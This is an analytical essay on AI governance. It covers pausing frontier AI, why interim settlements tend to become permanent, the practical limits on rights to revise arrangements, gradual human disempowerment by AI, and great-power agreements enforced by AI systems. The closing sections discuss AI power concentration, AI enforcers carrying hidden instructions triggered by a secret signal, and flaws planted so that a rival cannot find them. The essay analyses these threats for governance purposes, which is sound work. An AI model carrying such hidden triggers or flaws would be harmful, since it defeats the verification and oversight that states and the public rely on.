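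A more detailed plan combines the two. The United States would commit in advance to a one-month pause that would begin once an expert panel decided that an intelligence explosion was starting. The panel would consider technical tests, investment in AI and economic data. Other countries that verifiably paused too and did not steal American models could send delegates to draft treaties on further AI development, new weapons, space resources, digital beings and the protection of democracy.

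A pause at that moment would be worth more than one today. Politicians would take the danger more seriously, and delegates could use better AI advisers. If progress had already reached ten times its normal pace, a month's pause would hold back about ten months' worth of ordinary progress. If governments knew that a convention was coming, they would have a reason to prepare their positions.

However, the convention's agenda is far too long for a month. In 1945, delegates in San Francisco needed two months to finish the United Nations Charter, although the great powers had agreed on much of it the previous autumn. The convention could finish in a month only if negotiators had written most of the drafts beforehand, or if it set only temporary rules on irreversible choices, such as launching probes to other stars. MacAskill allows for the second option, since his delegates could adopt a one-year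 constitution and then renegotiate it.

The panel would also be under heavy pressure. If it acted too early, delegates would argue about a danger that still seemed remote, and the US would have used up the one pause it had promised. If it acted too late, the leader might already be too strong for anyone to hold it to the result. The panel should therefore meet on a fixed schedule, and any participating country should be able to demand an extra meeting, so that a government that wants to keep racing cannot avoid consulting it.

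The plan's greatest weakness is what happens if the delegates fail to agree. If development resumes after a month even without an agreement, a leading country that dislikes the proposed treaties only has to stall. If the pause continues until everyone agrees, countries that are behind can stall instead, and the result may resemble the whaling moratorium. A compromise would be to let development resume slowly, with a limit on computing power and a ban on the few actions that nobody could reverse, until the delegates agreed on something else.

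### Extending a short pause step by step

MacAskill argues for a short pause mainly because it could be extended. By the end of the month, leaders might decide they needed another, and then several more. He presents this as a benign version of "lock-in escape velocity", in which a government uses each secure period to secure a longer one. Leaders would also draw on the latest evidence and advice each time they decided how long to wait.

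The length of each extension strongly affects how long a pause is likely to last. Suppose a pause begins with one month and each further month has an 80% chance of approval. It will last five months on average, and the chance that it lasts a full year is only about 9%. If each approval has a 95% chance, the chance of a full year rises to 57%. If the extensions instead last two, four and then eight months, three approvals are enough for a 15-month pause, and at 80% each, the chance of getting all three is about 51%.

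However, Jacob Watts, a reader of MacAskill's essay, pointed out that a series of longer-lasting constitutions could gradually lock the world in, even if nobody was reflecting any harder. Watts also questioned whether the process would speed up at all. A ruler who wants power has the same motive at every stage, but leaders who pause to think may later decide against further reflection.

Some past moratoria support MacAskill's view. Swiss voters approved a five-year ban on genetically modified crops, and with extensions it will have lasted 25 years by 2030. WTO members kept renewing their promise for even longer. But most participants gave up little under these moratoria. OpenAI gave up a lot during its two pauses, and it ended both within weeks, once it judged that it had fixed the weaknesses that led to them. A general pause on frontier AI would require a far greater sacrifice, so leaders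 would probably extend it only if they feared what would happen when it ended.

Openly planning for extensions may also make it harder to get agreement on the first month. Another reader, OscarD, expects people who favour rapid progress to see a one-month pause as the start of a slippery slope. He does not recommend hiding the plan. Hiding it would be a mistake, because opponents who discovered it would have good reason to distrust later promises. A cap on the pause's total length, which participants could exceed only by making a new agreement, would partly answer this objection.

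### Do pauses help those who keep going?

Amodei thinks a general pause would benefit authoritarian states. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because, in his view, such states must not build powerful AI first. The recombinant-DNA pause lends this worry some support, because while biologists around the world held back, the Soviet government was secretly building a biological-weapons programme that would use genetic engineering.

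How much a rival gains by refusing to join a pause depends on how long the pause lasts and how far ahead the pausing side is. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than six to twelve months in most cases. If Chinese developers kept working at the same speed, a one-month American pause would use up a twelfth to a sixth of that lead, and the US would still reach the critical stage first. A year-long pause could use up all of it. If rivals refuse to join, the step-by-step approach therefore works for only a few steps.

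The loss may be smaller in practice. A rival that learns from the leader's published research or copies the behaviour of its models will have less to copy during a pause. A rival might also plan to steal the model. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* notes that Anthropic wants to use its delay to strengthen security, and a month spent protecting a model's weights could prevent a theft that would have wiped out the lead. If the danger is that developers lose control of their systems, a rival that hurries ahead may bring disaster on itself as well as on everyone else, though this will deter only rivals whose leaders believe it.

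Competition within a country is easier to deal with, because a law can bind every developer at once. Amodei proposes a law that would make companies wait 60–90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones, and would let an agency extend the wait. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI has echoed the call for guardrails. Lifland estimates that such a waiting period, if it applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. That is useful, but he believes making superintelligence safe would take many years, far longer than any American lead.

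He therefore wants the US to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the US would resume, but only as fast as it needed to stay ahead. Pausing first avoids the problem with promising to pause only after every rival does, which lets each side wait for the other. The US would give up part of its lead for a chance at a much longer pause. To limit that loss, it could announce beforehand how many weeks it would wait for a reply and what would count as joining, such as admitting inspectors to the largest data centres. Inspectors might still miss a hidden data centre, so the longer the pause, the more its members would have to invest in detecting cheating.

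## Why interim settlements become permanent

Switzerland's five-year ban on genetically modified crops is in its third decade, and the whaling moratorium is in its fifth. These cases do not show how often temporary decisions last, or why. The best measurement of how long political decisions last comes from the economist Zach Freitas-Groff, who studied state referendums in the United States. When he announced the study (Freitas-Groff 2023), Oregon had an income tax and neighbouring Washington did not, seemingly because of choices made nearly a century earlier, and he wanted to know whether such persistence was typical.

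### What happens after a close vote

Freitas-Groff compared only referendums that passed or failed by less than 2.5 percentage points, measured from the share needed to pass, usually 50%. Popular proposals are more likely both to pass and to survive, so a comparison of all referendums would confuse the effect of passing with the effect of popularity. A proposal that wins 50.4% of the vote is probably about as popular as one that wins 49.6%, and rain on polling day might have reversed either result.

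Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. They fit one curve to the later history of proposals that failed and another to the later history of proposals that passed, then measure the jump between the curves at the passing threshold. If nothing else changes abruptly at that threshold, passage must have caused the jump.

According to an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy*, one study covers more than 800 state policies put to close votes since 1900. Passing a referendum raised the chance that the policy was in force 20, 40 or 100 years later by over 40 percentage points. After a century, just under 80% of the proposals that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed. If passing a proposal never makes it less likely to be in force, then in about 40 cases out of 100, a few votes determined whether the policy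 was in force a century later.

Supporters of a defeated proposal get further chances, but mostly early on. Many proposals that narrowly lost passed within a few years or decades, after which the gap stopped closing. *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023) applied the same method to local votes on preserving land and found that places where a proposal narrowly failed held about 0.5 more referendums afterwards than places where one narrowly passed.

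Freitas-Groff argues that policies last because people stop paying attention to them. An issue reaches the ballot when interest in it is unusually high, and interest then falls back to its normal level. *Zach Freitas-Groff*, a short summary of the research from Stanford IRiSS, calls this a model of "time-varying political interest". Consistent with this, policies persisted less when the public could be expected to take more interest in them later. Policies with large effects lasted about as long as minor ones, and he found no sign that voters changed their minds once a policy was in force.

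A law can last for decades because legislators rarely reconsider it. Suppose a law has an even chance of surviving each time they do. If they reconsider it every year, it has a 3% chance of lasting five years. If they reconsider it in only one year out of a hundred on average, it has an 82% chance of lasting forty years, even though it is no more popular.

Temporary laws are less likely to last than ordinary ones. Most laws stay in force if nobody acts, but a law with an expiry date should lapse, and most of the temporary laws in the Israeli study did expire. The result applies much better to arrangements that their makers call provisional but that continue until somebody replaces them.

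The study also counted a policy as in force if some version of it was. Where people could bargain over amounts, as with taxes, a defeated proposal was more likely to return in a weaker form, so the original vote mattered less. The study mainly covers American states, where a majority can usually change a law if it cares enough, whereas changing a treaty often requires the consent of every party.

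### A line that everyone expects to hold

Some interim arrangements last even though people keep paying attention to them. Military commanders halted the Korean War on 27 July 1953 "until a final peaceful settlement is achieved", and almost two million soldiers still stand ready to resume it. The text of the armistice, reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database's *Agreement between the Commander-in-Chief, United Nations Command, on the one hand* (1953), recommends a political conference within three months but keeps the armistice in force until the two sides expressly replace it. Governments met in Geneva in 1954 but failed to agree on Korea, so the armistice stayed in force.

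The Korean Armistice Agreement was still in force on its 73rd anniversary. The American general who leads the United Nations Command marked the day by calling it "not a peace treaty" but a framework that had preserved peace, according to The Korea Times' *UNC commander calls Armistice Agreement foundation for peace on Korean Peninsula* (2026). The armistice has lasted far longer than planned, but that is not necessarily a failure, since ending it without a treaty could have been much worse.

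The 1953 Korean armistice banned both sides from bringing in additional weapons, except to replace old ones piece for piece. In 1957, the United States announced that it would no longer observe this ban. The line dividing the two armies outlived it because each army can safely stay on its own side only if it expects the other to do the same. The economist Thomas Schelling used the term "focal point" for a solution that people choose because everyone expects everyone else to choose it. A line five kilometres further north might have served just as well in 1953, but an army that tried to move the line today would make its opponent wonder where it intended to stop.

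An interim line can become permanent even if it is imprecise. Antena 3's *Granița pe care nimeni nu o mai găsește*, citing The New York Times, reports that negotiators drew the line between the two Koreas by hand in pencil, and that the pencil mark covers a strip about 50 metres wide on the ground. Fewer than 200 of the original 1,292 markers remain, and each army now has its own version of the line. In 2026, mines wounded three South Korean soldiers near it, and each government blamed the other. Both accept that there is a line, but they may still fight over where it runs.

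Drafters cannot keep an interim line from becoming permanent by denying that it is a border. In the *Egyptian-Israeli General Armistice Agreement* (1949), published by the United Nations, the two governments agreed that their armistice line was not "in any sense" a political or territorial boundary. After one year, either could demand a conference to revise most of the agreement, and the other had to attend. If the conference failed, either could take the dispute to the Security Council. Israel's prime minister, David Ben-Gurion, told parliament that the similar agreement with Jordan was "purely military" and settled no territorial questions for the moment, according to the legal journal JUSTICE.

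Israel captured territory beyond the 1949 armistice lines in the 1967 war, but diplomats kept using them. The UN Security Council declared in a resolution that it would not recognize changes to the lines of 4 June 1967, which largely follow those of 1949, unless the parties negotiated them (United Nations, 2016). The Israeli think tank JCFA objected that this was new and contradicted a 1967 resolution, which had called for "secure and recognized boundaries" without naming a line. The armistice terms support the objection that nobody had agreed to a border in 1949. But negotiators needed a line to measure proposals against, and this was the only one they all knew.

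Egypt and Israel replaced their armistice with a peace treaty in 1979. It set their border along the old boundary between Egypt and British-ruled Palestine, which both governments already knew. A without-prejudice clause can preserve claims in court, but an interim line is much easier to abandon if people can agree on which line to expect instead.

### Revenue that budgets come to rely on

Britain's income tax is still formally temporary. William Pitt introduced it in 1799 to pay for war with France, and Parliament abolished it in 1816, the year after Waterloo, by 238 votes to 201, against the government's wishes. Robert Peel brought it back in 1842 for three years and used the money to cut import duties on hundreds of goods. This made the tax hard to end, because it now replaced much of the revenue from those duties.

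In 1853, William Gladstone scheduled Britain's income tax to shrink in steps and end in 1860. Then the Crimean War broke out and he raised it instead. In the 1874 election he promised to abolish it, but he lost. Parliament still has to impose the tax anew every year and can use that vote to change the rates, but the tax now provides about a quarter of the government's revenue, so no party can seriously propose letting it lapse.

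Japan raised its petrol tax in 1974 as a two-year "provisional" measure to pay for roads, and its parliament then kept extending the higher rate. By 2008, the increase added 25.1 yen per litre to a basic tax of 28.7 yen. That April, the opposition, which controlled the upper house, let the extra tax lapse. Petrol became cheaper, but local governments suspended road projects that relied on the money, and the ruling coalition used its large majority in the lower house to restore the tax a month later.

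The government stopped reserving the money for roads in 2009, which removed the original reason for the higher rate. An opposition party won that year's election after promising to abolish the extra tax, but once in office it kept the same amount under a different name. Ministers from either party faced the same budget shortfall.

Japan finally abolished the extra petrol tax on 31 December 2025. High prices had made the tax a prominent issue again, and the ruling parties needed the opposition's help because they had lost their majorities in both houses. The tax was also much easier to give up than Britain's income tax because it brought in only about a trillion yen a year, around 1% of the national budget.

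A government that wants a temporary tax to stay temporary should avoid spending the proceeds on anything permanent. It could repay debt or pay for a single project instead. The thirty states in the asteroid example do something similar by putting their revenue into an account. If they began paying teachers from it, they would find it much harder to let the mining licence expire.

### Buildings and jobs

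West Germany's founders chose Bonn as the seat of government in 1949 partly because it was too small for anyone to mistake for a permanent capital. Parliament promised to move to Berlin after free elections throughout Berlin and the Soviet zone. By the time that condition was met in 1990, officials had spent four decades buying homes in Bonn, and parliament was building a new chamber there.

In June 1991, members of the German parliament voted to move from Bonn to Berlin by just 338 votes to 320. If the decision had needed 60%, parliament would have stayed in Bonn. Its new chamber there opened in 1992, after members had already decided to leave, and they did not move until 1999, fifty years after the founders had promised the move. The government paid Bonn 2.8 billion marks in compensation and left several ministries' main offices there. Without these concessions and the bare-majority rule,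 the move would not have happened.

Coate and Morris's *Policy Persistence* offers a theory of why this sort of promise becomes harder to keep. People who benefit from a policy take steps that make it worth more to them, so they will pay more to preserve it. Suppose hosting the government is worth 20 units a year to a town and costs the rest of the country 30. The country as a whole would gain by moving the government at once. But if the townspeople first build hotels and offices that would stand empty without it, losing the government might cost them 50 units a year. They would then fight much harder to keep it, and moving it would no longer be worthwhile for the country as a whole.

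In Coate and Morris's model, policies can create their own support, and politics can produce one series of policies even when another would have left some people better off and nobody worse off. Freitas-Groff found no sign that referendum policies generally create their own support. Both may be right, because few of those policies concentrate their benefits on one town as heavily as a seat of government does.

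The European Union's provisional seats have outlasted Bonn's. In 1952, the founders of its first institutions could not agree on one city, so officials began work in Luxembourg while the assembly met in Strasbourg, which already had a suitable chamber. Later institutions began work in Brussels. In 1965, governments called all three cities "provisional" places of work. They confirmed the arrangement in 1992 and then wrote it into a treaty.

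The EU treaties require the European Parliament to hold twelve sessions a year in Strasbourg, although its committees meet in Brussels. The EU's auditors estimated in 2014 that leaving Strasbourg would save €114 million a year. In 2013, the parliament's members voted 483 to 141 (77%) for the right to choose their own seat. But changing the treaty requires every member state to agree, including France, which does not want to lose Strasbourg. The German parliament, by contrast, was able to leave Bonn with 51% of its members' votes.

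### A replacement that never arrives

Even an arrangement without a powerful defender can last if its makers expect something else to end it. In October 1947, 23 countries signed the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) to lower tariffs while they were still negotiating a permanent International Trade Organization. Eight of them began applying the agreement in January 1948 under a "protocol of provisional application", and others soon followed. The new organization's charter would have replaced most of GATT's rules.

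The US Congress never approved the charter of the International Trade Organization, and President Truman stopped asking it to in 1950. Other governments saw little point in an organization without the largest trading nation. GATT had no end date, so it continued. Its secretariat was formally that of an "interim commission" for the organization, which was never created.

GATT's success also made a replacement less urgent. Governments used it to negotiate several rounds of tariff cuts, and many benefited from its provisional status, which let them keep older laws that broke some of the rules. One such law reserved shipping between American ports for ships built in the United States. Any country could leave GATT on 60 days' notice, but leaving did little for a country that wanted a better agreement, because it needed most of the others to build a successor.

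The World Trade Organization replaced this system in 1995, after 47 years. Its founders avoided the earlier mistake of leaving the old arrangement available to countries that disliked the new one. The United States and the European Community planned to withdraw from the 1947 agreement once they had joined the new organization, so a country that stayed out would have lost its guaranteed access to the two largest markets.

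### Interim arrangements that ended

Armistice lines and provisional capitals are well known because they lasted, so they are a poor guide to how long temporary arrangements usually last. Suppose governments make 1,000 such arrangements, and 60% of those still in force end each decade. After fifty years, about ten will remain. Those ten will get nearly all the attention, although most of the others ended on time or soon after.

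South Africa's interim constitution took effect in April 1994, with the country's first democratic election, and lasted less than three years. The two houses of the new parliament, sitting together as a Constitutional Assembly, had two years to adopt a permanent constitution by a two-thirds majority. The new Constitutional Court then had to certify that the text complied with 34 principles the parties had agreed on before the election.

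The negotiators also planned for a deadlock. If the Assembly could not reach a two-thirds majority, a panel of experts would seek a compromise. If that failed, a simple majority could send a text to a referendum, where it would need 60% of the vote. If voters rejected it, the country would elect a new Assembly, which would have one more year to finish.

This default gave the smaller parties a strong reason to compromise. The African National Congress had won nearly 63% of the vote in 1994, so it had a good chance of winning a referendum without them. The 34 principles limited what the party could impose. The Assembly adopted a constitution in May 1996, just before the deadline. The court refused to certify it, the Assembly revised it, and the final text took effect in February 1997. The interim constitution remained in force until then, so the court could reject a draft and the country would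 still have a constitution.

Nepal adopted an interim constitution in 2007 and gave an elected assembly two years to write a permanent one. The assembly extended its own deadline four times before the Supreme Court barred further extensions. It dissolved in 2012 without producing a constitution, and the interim text had no provision for that outcome. Nepal had to elect a second assembly, which completed the constitution in 2015.

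| Interim arrangement | Deadline for a successor | Who had to produce it | What happened without agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa's constitution, 1994 | Two years | An elected assembly | Experts, then a referendum, then a new election | Replaced in under three years |
| Nepal's constitution, 2007 | Two years, extended four times | An elected assembly | The interim text had no procedure for this | Replaced after more than eight years |
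| GATT, 1948 | None | Governments, with the approval of their legislatures | GATT continued | Replaced after 47 years |
| Korean armistice, 1953 | A conference within three months, but only as a recommendation | The governments on both sides | The armistice continued | Still in force |
| European seats, 1952 | None | Member states, unanimously | The seats stayed where they were | Made permanent |

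South Africa had two advantages that drafting could not provide: its main parties wanted the interim period to end, and they had already settled many of the hardest questions before it began. Intelsat's members also replaced their interim agreements, and did so while the strongest of them still needed the others. A deadline, a responsible body and a default that keeps the process moving towards a decision make success more likely, but they cannot make the parties want a decision.

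### Predicting which arrangements will last

An interim arrangement is more likely to become permanent if:

- it continues when nobody acts;
- somebody who would lose from a change can block it;
- nobody has to produce a successor by a fixed date, or nothing happens if they miss it;
- budgets, buildings or jobs depend on it, and nobody has arranged to compensate the people who would lose them;
- people cannot easily agree on another line, number or place;
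- those who want a change lose interest sooner than those who benefit.

These predictors come from one large study and a handful of cases, so they can't be used to estimate the probability that an interim settlement will become permanent. The default seems to matter most. Using these predictors also means assuming that people run the arrangement. If AI systems enforced its terms, it could outlast everyone who benefited from it.

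Suppose the thirty states also build shared data centres, and for the first three years divide the computing power according to what each contributed. The largest contributor gets 40%. If the shares continue until the members agree on new ones, nearly everything on the list applies. Researchers in each country will plan projects that need their current share, and companies will hire people to run them. Everyone will know the 40% figure, while each alternative formula will have only a few supporters. If changes need unanimity, the largest contributor can block them all.

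The drafters could make the shares shrink when talks fail. If each state lost a tenth of its remaining share every year after the deadline, the largest share would fall from 40% to about 29% after three years and 21% after six. The agency could rent out the spare capacity by the month, so nobody came to depend on it. The largest contributor would have a growing reason to settle, though it might contribute less at the start if it expected to lose its share.

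It also matters whether the drafters fix percentages or amounts. Suppose the data centres start with 100 units of computing power and their capacity doubles every year. After three years, a state with a right to 40% will have 320 of the 800 units, while a state with a right to 40 units will have 5% of them. As long as capacity keeps growing, the right to a fixed amount will soon matter much less, even if it lasts just as long, and the members can divide the new capacity without taking anything away from anyone.

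Seats in an international AI body carry a greater risk, because their holders may also vote on who gets them next. Suppose five founding states receive seats on a fifteen-member council for its first four years. If they keep those seats until two-thirds of the council votes for a new system, the five need only one more member to block any change. It would be safer for the seats to fall vacant after four years and for all member states to elect the new holders, with the founders voting like everyone else. If the election ran late, the other ten members could keep making routine decisions.

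MacAskill's draft treaty for an AGI project has several of these predictors of permanence. It sets no default for what happens if members cannot agree on new terms, and it lets the United States block amendments. The project's American data centres would also provide jobs and tax revenue that the US would not want to lose. The treaty's drafters could follow South Africa's example by agreeing on binding principles for the final shares before the project starts, and by naming a body that can put a proposal to all the members if the founders cannot agree.

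The choice of a host city needs similar care. If a new AI agency builds its headquarters in the first city that offers it land, it will probably still be there in fifty years. The agency could instead rent offices and hold meetings in several countries until its members choose a permanent seat, though this would cost more and might make it harder to hire good staff.

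## Having the right to revise and being able to use it

People who have a formal right to change an arrangement often cannot do everything needed to use it. An agency that rents its offices can leave them cheaply, but somebody still has to call the vote, win it and organize the move. UN members have been able to call a review of the organization's Charter since 1945, but have never held one. Voters in fourteen American states get regular chances to call a convention to rewrite their constitutions, but last did so in 1984. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in 2023 but took him back within five days.

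### The conference that the UN has never held

At the 1945 San Francisco conference, many smaller countries objected to giving the Security Council's five permanent members a veto. According to Truthdig's *Momentum, Finally, To Change the UN Charter* (2026), the American delegate John Foster Dulles acknowledged that these countries accepted the Charter only because it assured them "an opportunity to review it in the light of experience". The article, which supports a review, describes this as a bargain to hold a conference within ten years.

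Article 109, reprinted in the United Nations' *Chapter XVIII*, required only that if no conference had met before the General Assembly's tenth annual session, a proposal to call one would go on that session's agenda. The proposal could then pass with a simple majority of the Assembly, instead of the usual two thirds, and the votes of any seven Security Council members.

When the session came in 1955, few governments wanted a conference soon. The US State Department's *Position Paper Prepared in the Bureau of International Organization Affairs* lists Britain and France as the strongest opponents outside the Soviet bloc. Governments expected the Soviet Union to reject any change to the veto, and generally blamed the UN's weaknesses on its members' policies, not on the Charter. The United States wanted to agree in principle to hold a conference without setting a date, partly because it had an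 election in 1956.

The Assembly decided that a conference "shall be held at an appropriate time", and the Council agreed by nine votes to one in *Security Council resolution 110 (1955)*. A committee was supposed to work out the arrangements. It met in 1967 and recommended that the Assembly keep it going, according to the UN General Assembly's *Report of the Committee on Arrangements for a Conference* (1967). Governments had used their one chance at the lower threshold on a decision that set no date for the conference.

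The permanent members could not stop a conference to review the UN Charter today, because calling one takes two thirds of the General Assembly and any nine of the Security Council's fifteen members, ten of whom are elected. But any change to the Charter needs ratification by 129 of the UN's 193 members, including all five permanent members of the Council. Ryan (2026), in *Reviewing the UN Charter*, accepts that no procedure can get around this, but points out that permanent members sometimes change their minds. In 1963, four of the five voted against enlarging the Council or abstained, yet all five had ratified the change by August 1965. Ryan thinks the UN's many newly independent members had altered the permanent members' calculations.

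But enlargement left the veto untouched, so it was a much smaller concession than smaller states would seek now. Ryan argues a conference would still be useful, because governments could adopt declarations that need no ratification and make the permanent members defend their position in public. Brazil, India and South Africa called for a conference in 2024, and Japan's prime minister called for a review of the Charter in September 2026.

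### States that ask their voters

Elected officials often have a stake in the system that a new constitution would change. Fourteen American states therefore require a vote every ten to twenty years on whether to call a constitutional convention, even if the legislature has not proposed one. Rhode Island called a convention in 1984. *Conventional Wisdom?*, a study of public support for conventions, counts 31 failed referendums since then in the other thirteen states. Voters in six states have refused to call a convention since the start of 2020.

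The latest example is Michigan, which votes every 16 years on whether to hold a constitutional convention. In 2010, 66.6% of voters said no, according to Arab American News' *Two statewide proposals head to Michigan’s November ballot* (2026). Voters rejected a convention again on 3 November 2026, with 75.6% against in an early count of 16% of the votes (WKAR's *Michigan voters reject constitutional convention, approve campaign finance restrictions* (2026)).

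The expense does not explain much of this. The state expected a convention to cost about $10.2 million (CBS News, *Michigan Proposal 1 asks whether voters want a state constitutional convention*, 2026), or roughly $2 for each person who voted. House (2026) reports in *Michigan elections* that business, labour and advocacy groups spent nearly $3 million opposing the proposal. They warned that special interests could use a convention to undo provisions that voters had approved, such as a 2022 amendment protecting access to abortion.

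Michigan's voters could have rejected any new constitution that a convention proposed. But when they voted in November on whether to call a convention, they were comparing a constitution they knew with one that nobody had written. On the same day, they overwhelmingly approved a specific measure restricting political contributions. They seem to have been willing to change the rules when they could see what they would get, so their refusal to call a convention does not show that they were powerless.

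Florida gives voters more definite proposals. Every twenty years, a commission drafts amendments and puts them directly on the ballot, and in 2018 voters approved all seven. This also has a drawback, because the commission decides which changes voters must accept or reject together. For example, one of the seven amendments banned both offshore drilling and indoor vaping.

A majority vote for a constitutional convention does not always lead to one. concon.info's *Election Results for Constitutional Convention Calls from 1960 to Present* reports that Alaskans voted for a convention in 1970, but a lawsuit over how the state had run the referendum led to a second vote, which failed. In Hawaii, more people voted yes than no in 1996, but many left the question blank, and the state's supreme court ruled against a convention.

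Oklahoma's constitution required a referendum in 1990 on whether to call a constitutional convention, but the legislature refused to hold the vote. In 1994, voters rejected a proposal to remove the requirement, and the legislature still did not comply. Oklahomans last voted on a convention in 1970, according to Ballotpedia's *Constitutional convention*.

### Five days at OpenAI

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The nonprofit controlled the business and investors had no vote on its directors, so the directors had the legal power to dismiss him. But they depended on people who did not have to accept the decision.

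More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Loyalty was one reason, but many also had money at stake because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, signed the letter too. Investors could refuse to provide more money, and some reportedly considered suing.

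Microsoft made the employees' threat credible. It ran the computers that OpenAI used, had a licence to OpenAI's technology, and had reportedly paid only part of the investment it had promised. It offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. The researchers could rebuild their work quickly only with Microsoft's help, and Microsoft needed them because it had few of the people who knew how to improve the models it had licensed. Together they could recreate much of OpenAI somewhere the board had no authority.

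The directors had not prepared an alternative. They told Microsoft only shortly before the announcement and never gave the staff a detailed explanation. Their first interim chief executive joined the calls for Altman's return, so they appointed a second two days later. They also reportedly asked Anthropic's Dario Amodei about a merger, which he declined. Late on 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

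The law firm WilmerHale reviewed these events for OpenAI's new board. In March 2024, it concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion but too hastily, and that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. His return was therefore not necessarily a bad outcome. Employees who can reverse a reckless board's decision are a useful check, but the same threat to resign could also have protected a reckless chief executive.

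### Five conditions for a usable right

These cases suggest what people need besides legal authority:

- Knowledge that revision is needed: they have a source of information that the other side does not control. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later complained that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.
- Time to act: they can finish the revision before the other side makes it pointless. OpenAI's directors had only days before most of the staff might leave.
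- A workable alternative: they have a draft, a successor or another supplier ready. Michigan's voters had no draft to judge, and OpenAI's directors had no leader whom the staff would accept.
- Resources that the other side does not control: they can pay for the change and survive retaliation. OpenAI could not train its models without Microsoft's computers.
- Enforcement: somebody will carry out the decision over the objections of those who lose. Oklahoma's voters had nobody who would make the legislature hold the referendum.

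The probability *q* that a revision works depends on all five conditions. If each has an 80% chance of being met once the previous ones are, *q* is about 33%. Making one condition certain raises *q* to 41%. But if one has a 10% chance, making the other four certain cannot raise *q* above 10%, so drafters should work on the weakest condition first.

Some of these conditions can also substitute for one another. A party with a good alternative may never have to enforce anything, because the other side knows that party can leave. This is why OpenAI's employees could overrule its board without having a seat on it.

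### When votes and shares stop counting

OpenAI's employees had leverage because the company needed them. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people in general could lose such leverage to AI. Economies, governments and cultures have served human interests partly because they have needed people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI takes over these roles, companies and governments have less reason to keep people satisfied.

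This can happen without any AI system rebelling. A company replaces its staff with AI because its competitors have, and a ministry lets AI systems draft its rules because they work faster. The effects then reinforce one another. Companies that profit from automation can lobby for laws that allow more of it, while AI-generated media influence what voters ask for. People keep their votes and shares throughout, so there may be no obvious moment to resist.

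Suppose taxes on human work provide 60% of a government's revenue. If half of all workers go on strike, the government loses 30% of its revenue. Once AI systems do most of the work, these taxes might provide only 4%, and the same strike would cost the government 2%. Workers would still have the right to strike, but the government could ignore the strike.

Kulveit and colleagues compare this with countries whose governments are funded by oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. Norway is an encouraging exception because it remained democratic after becoming rich from oil, but it was already a stable democracy when it found the oil. It also still needed citizens to staff its courts, army and tax offices, whereas an automated state might not.

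In a reply on the forum LessWrong, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research doubted that this would happen if developers could cheaply align each AI system with its user's intentions. People could then have their AI systems manage their investments, warn them about threats to their influence and help them organize. He worries more that a small group might use AI to seize power. Critics can also point to pensioners, who do little paid work but have considerable political influence in many democracies.

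The comparison with pensioners is less reassuring than it looks, because pensioners live among workers and soldiers who are often their relatives and who expect to grow old themselves. Loyal AI assistants would be a real help, but mainly with some of the conditions.

| What people need | How AI could help | How AI could make it harder |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Assistants check accounts and contracts that few people have time to read | Officials rely on the systems under review for their information |
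| Time | Assistants draft a replacement within hours | Events outrun elections and courts |
| An alternative | People can design and test new services cheaply | Nobody remembers how to run a tax office without the current system |
| Independent resources | Dividends give people money to organize | Their income comes from the companies they want to restrain |
| Enforcement | AI systems carry out court orders reliably | Automated police obey whoever controls them |

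Greenblatt's objection depends on enforcement. Shares are valuable only as long as somebody makes companies pay dividends, and an assistant that notices a company cheating its owners cannot make it stop. The objection is strong if courts and police still answer to voters, because people can then live on what they own without having to work. But ownership offers little protection if the police answer to a few officials or to the company itself, however well each citizen's assistant behaves.

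Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to measure human influence, for example through the share of income that goes to human labour. A legislature could use such a measure to time a review. In the example above, if the review began when taxes on human work fell to 40% of revenue, a strike by half of all workers could still cost the government a fifth of its revenue.

### Agreements between great powers

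Unlike a shareholder, who can hope for help from a court, two great powers have no authority above them. Moorhouse's paper for Forethought describes several ways they might hold each other to an agreement.

One option is for the powers to grow at the same pace. Each watches the other and retaliates against small breaches, so neither gets far enough ahead to break the whole agreement safely. Suppose cooperation is worth 10 units a year to each power, and retaliation would cut this to 2. If a government values each year at 90% of the year before, it should break the agreement only if it could gain more than 82 units at once. If it values each year at only half of the year before, 18 units would be enough. Both figures depend on the other side still being able to retaliate.

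Moorhouse therefore wants each power's growth to be visible as well as balanced. Cold War arms control treaties relied on satellites and inspections, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences so that both sides stayed vulnerable. But the technologies that could give one power a decisive advantage may be easy to build in secret. Small measurement errors would also accumulate. If one power secretly grows 10% more than the other each year, it will be almost twice as large after seven years.

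Each power could instead use AI systems to bind itself to the terms. These systems might be authorized to retaliate against a breach even when retaliation no longer helps their owner. This would be a more refined version of Dead Hand, the Soviet system for launching nuclear missiles after an attack had killed the leadership. The systems might also be able to damage their own side if it cheats.

Proving to a rival what such a system will do is difficult. Its owner could hide an instruction that takes effect only on a secret signal, or replace the system after the inspectors leave. Inspectors would need lasting access to it, which might reveal military secrets, though Moorhouse hopes AI could help verify compliance without exposing them. A false alarm could also trigger retaliation. If each side's system has a 1% chance a year of retaliating by mistake, there is about a 63% chance that at least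 one will do so within fifty years.

The most ambitious option is for the powers to build an enforcer together, such as an impartial military force run by AI systems that follow the agreement. If humans ran the force, others would have reason to try to take control of it. Moorhouse suggests that AI systems designed by both sides could, in principle, be resistant to tampering and easy to verify. However, the side with better AI researchers might be able to plant a flaw that the other cannot find, and each side would have to trust the chips as well as the software.

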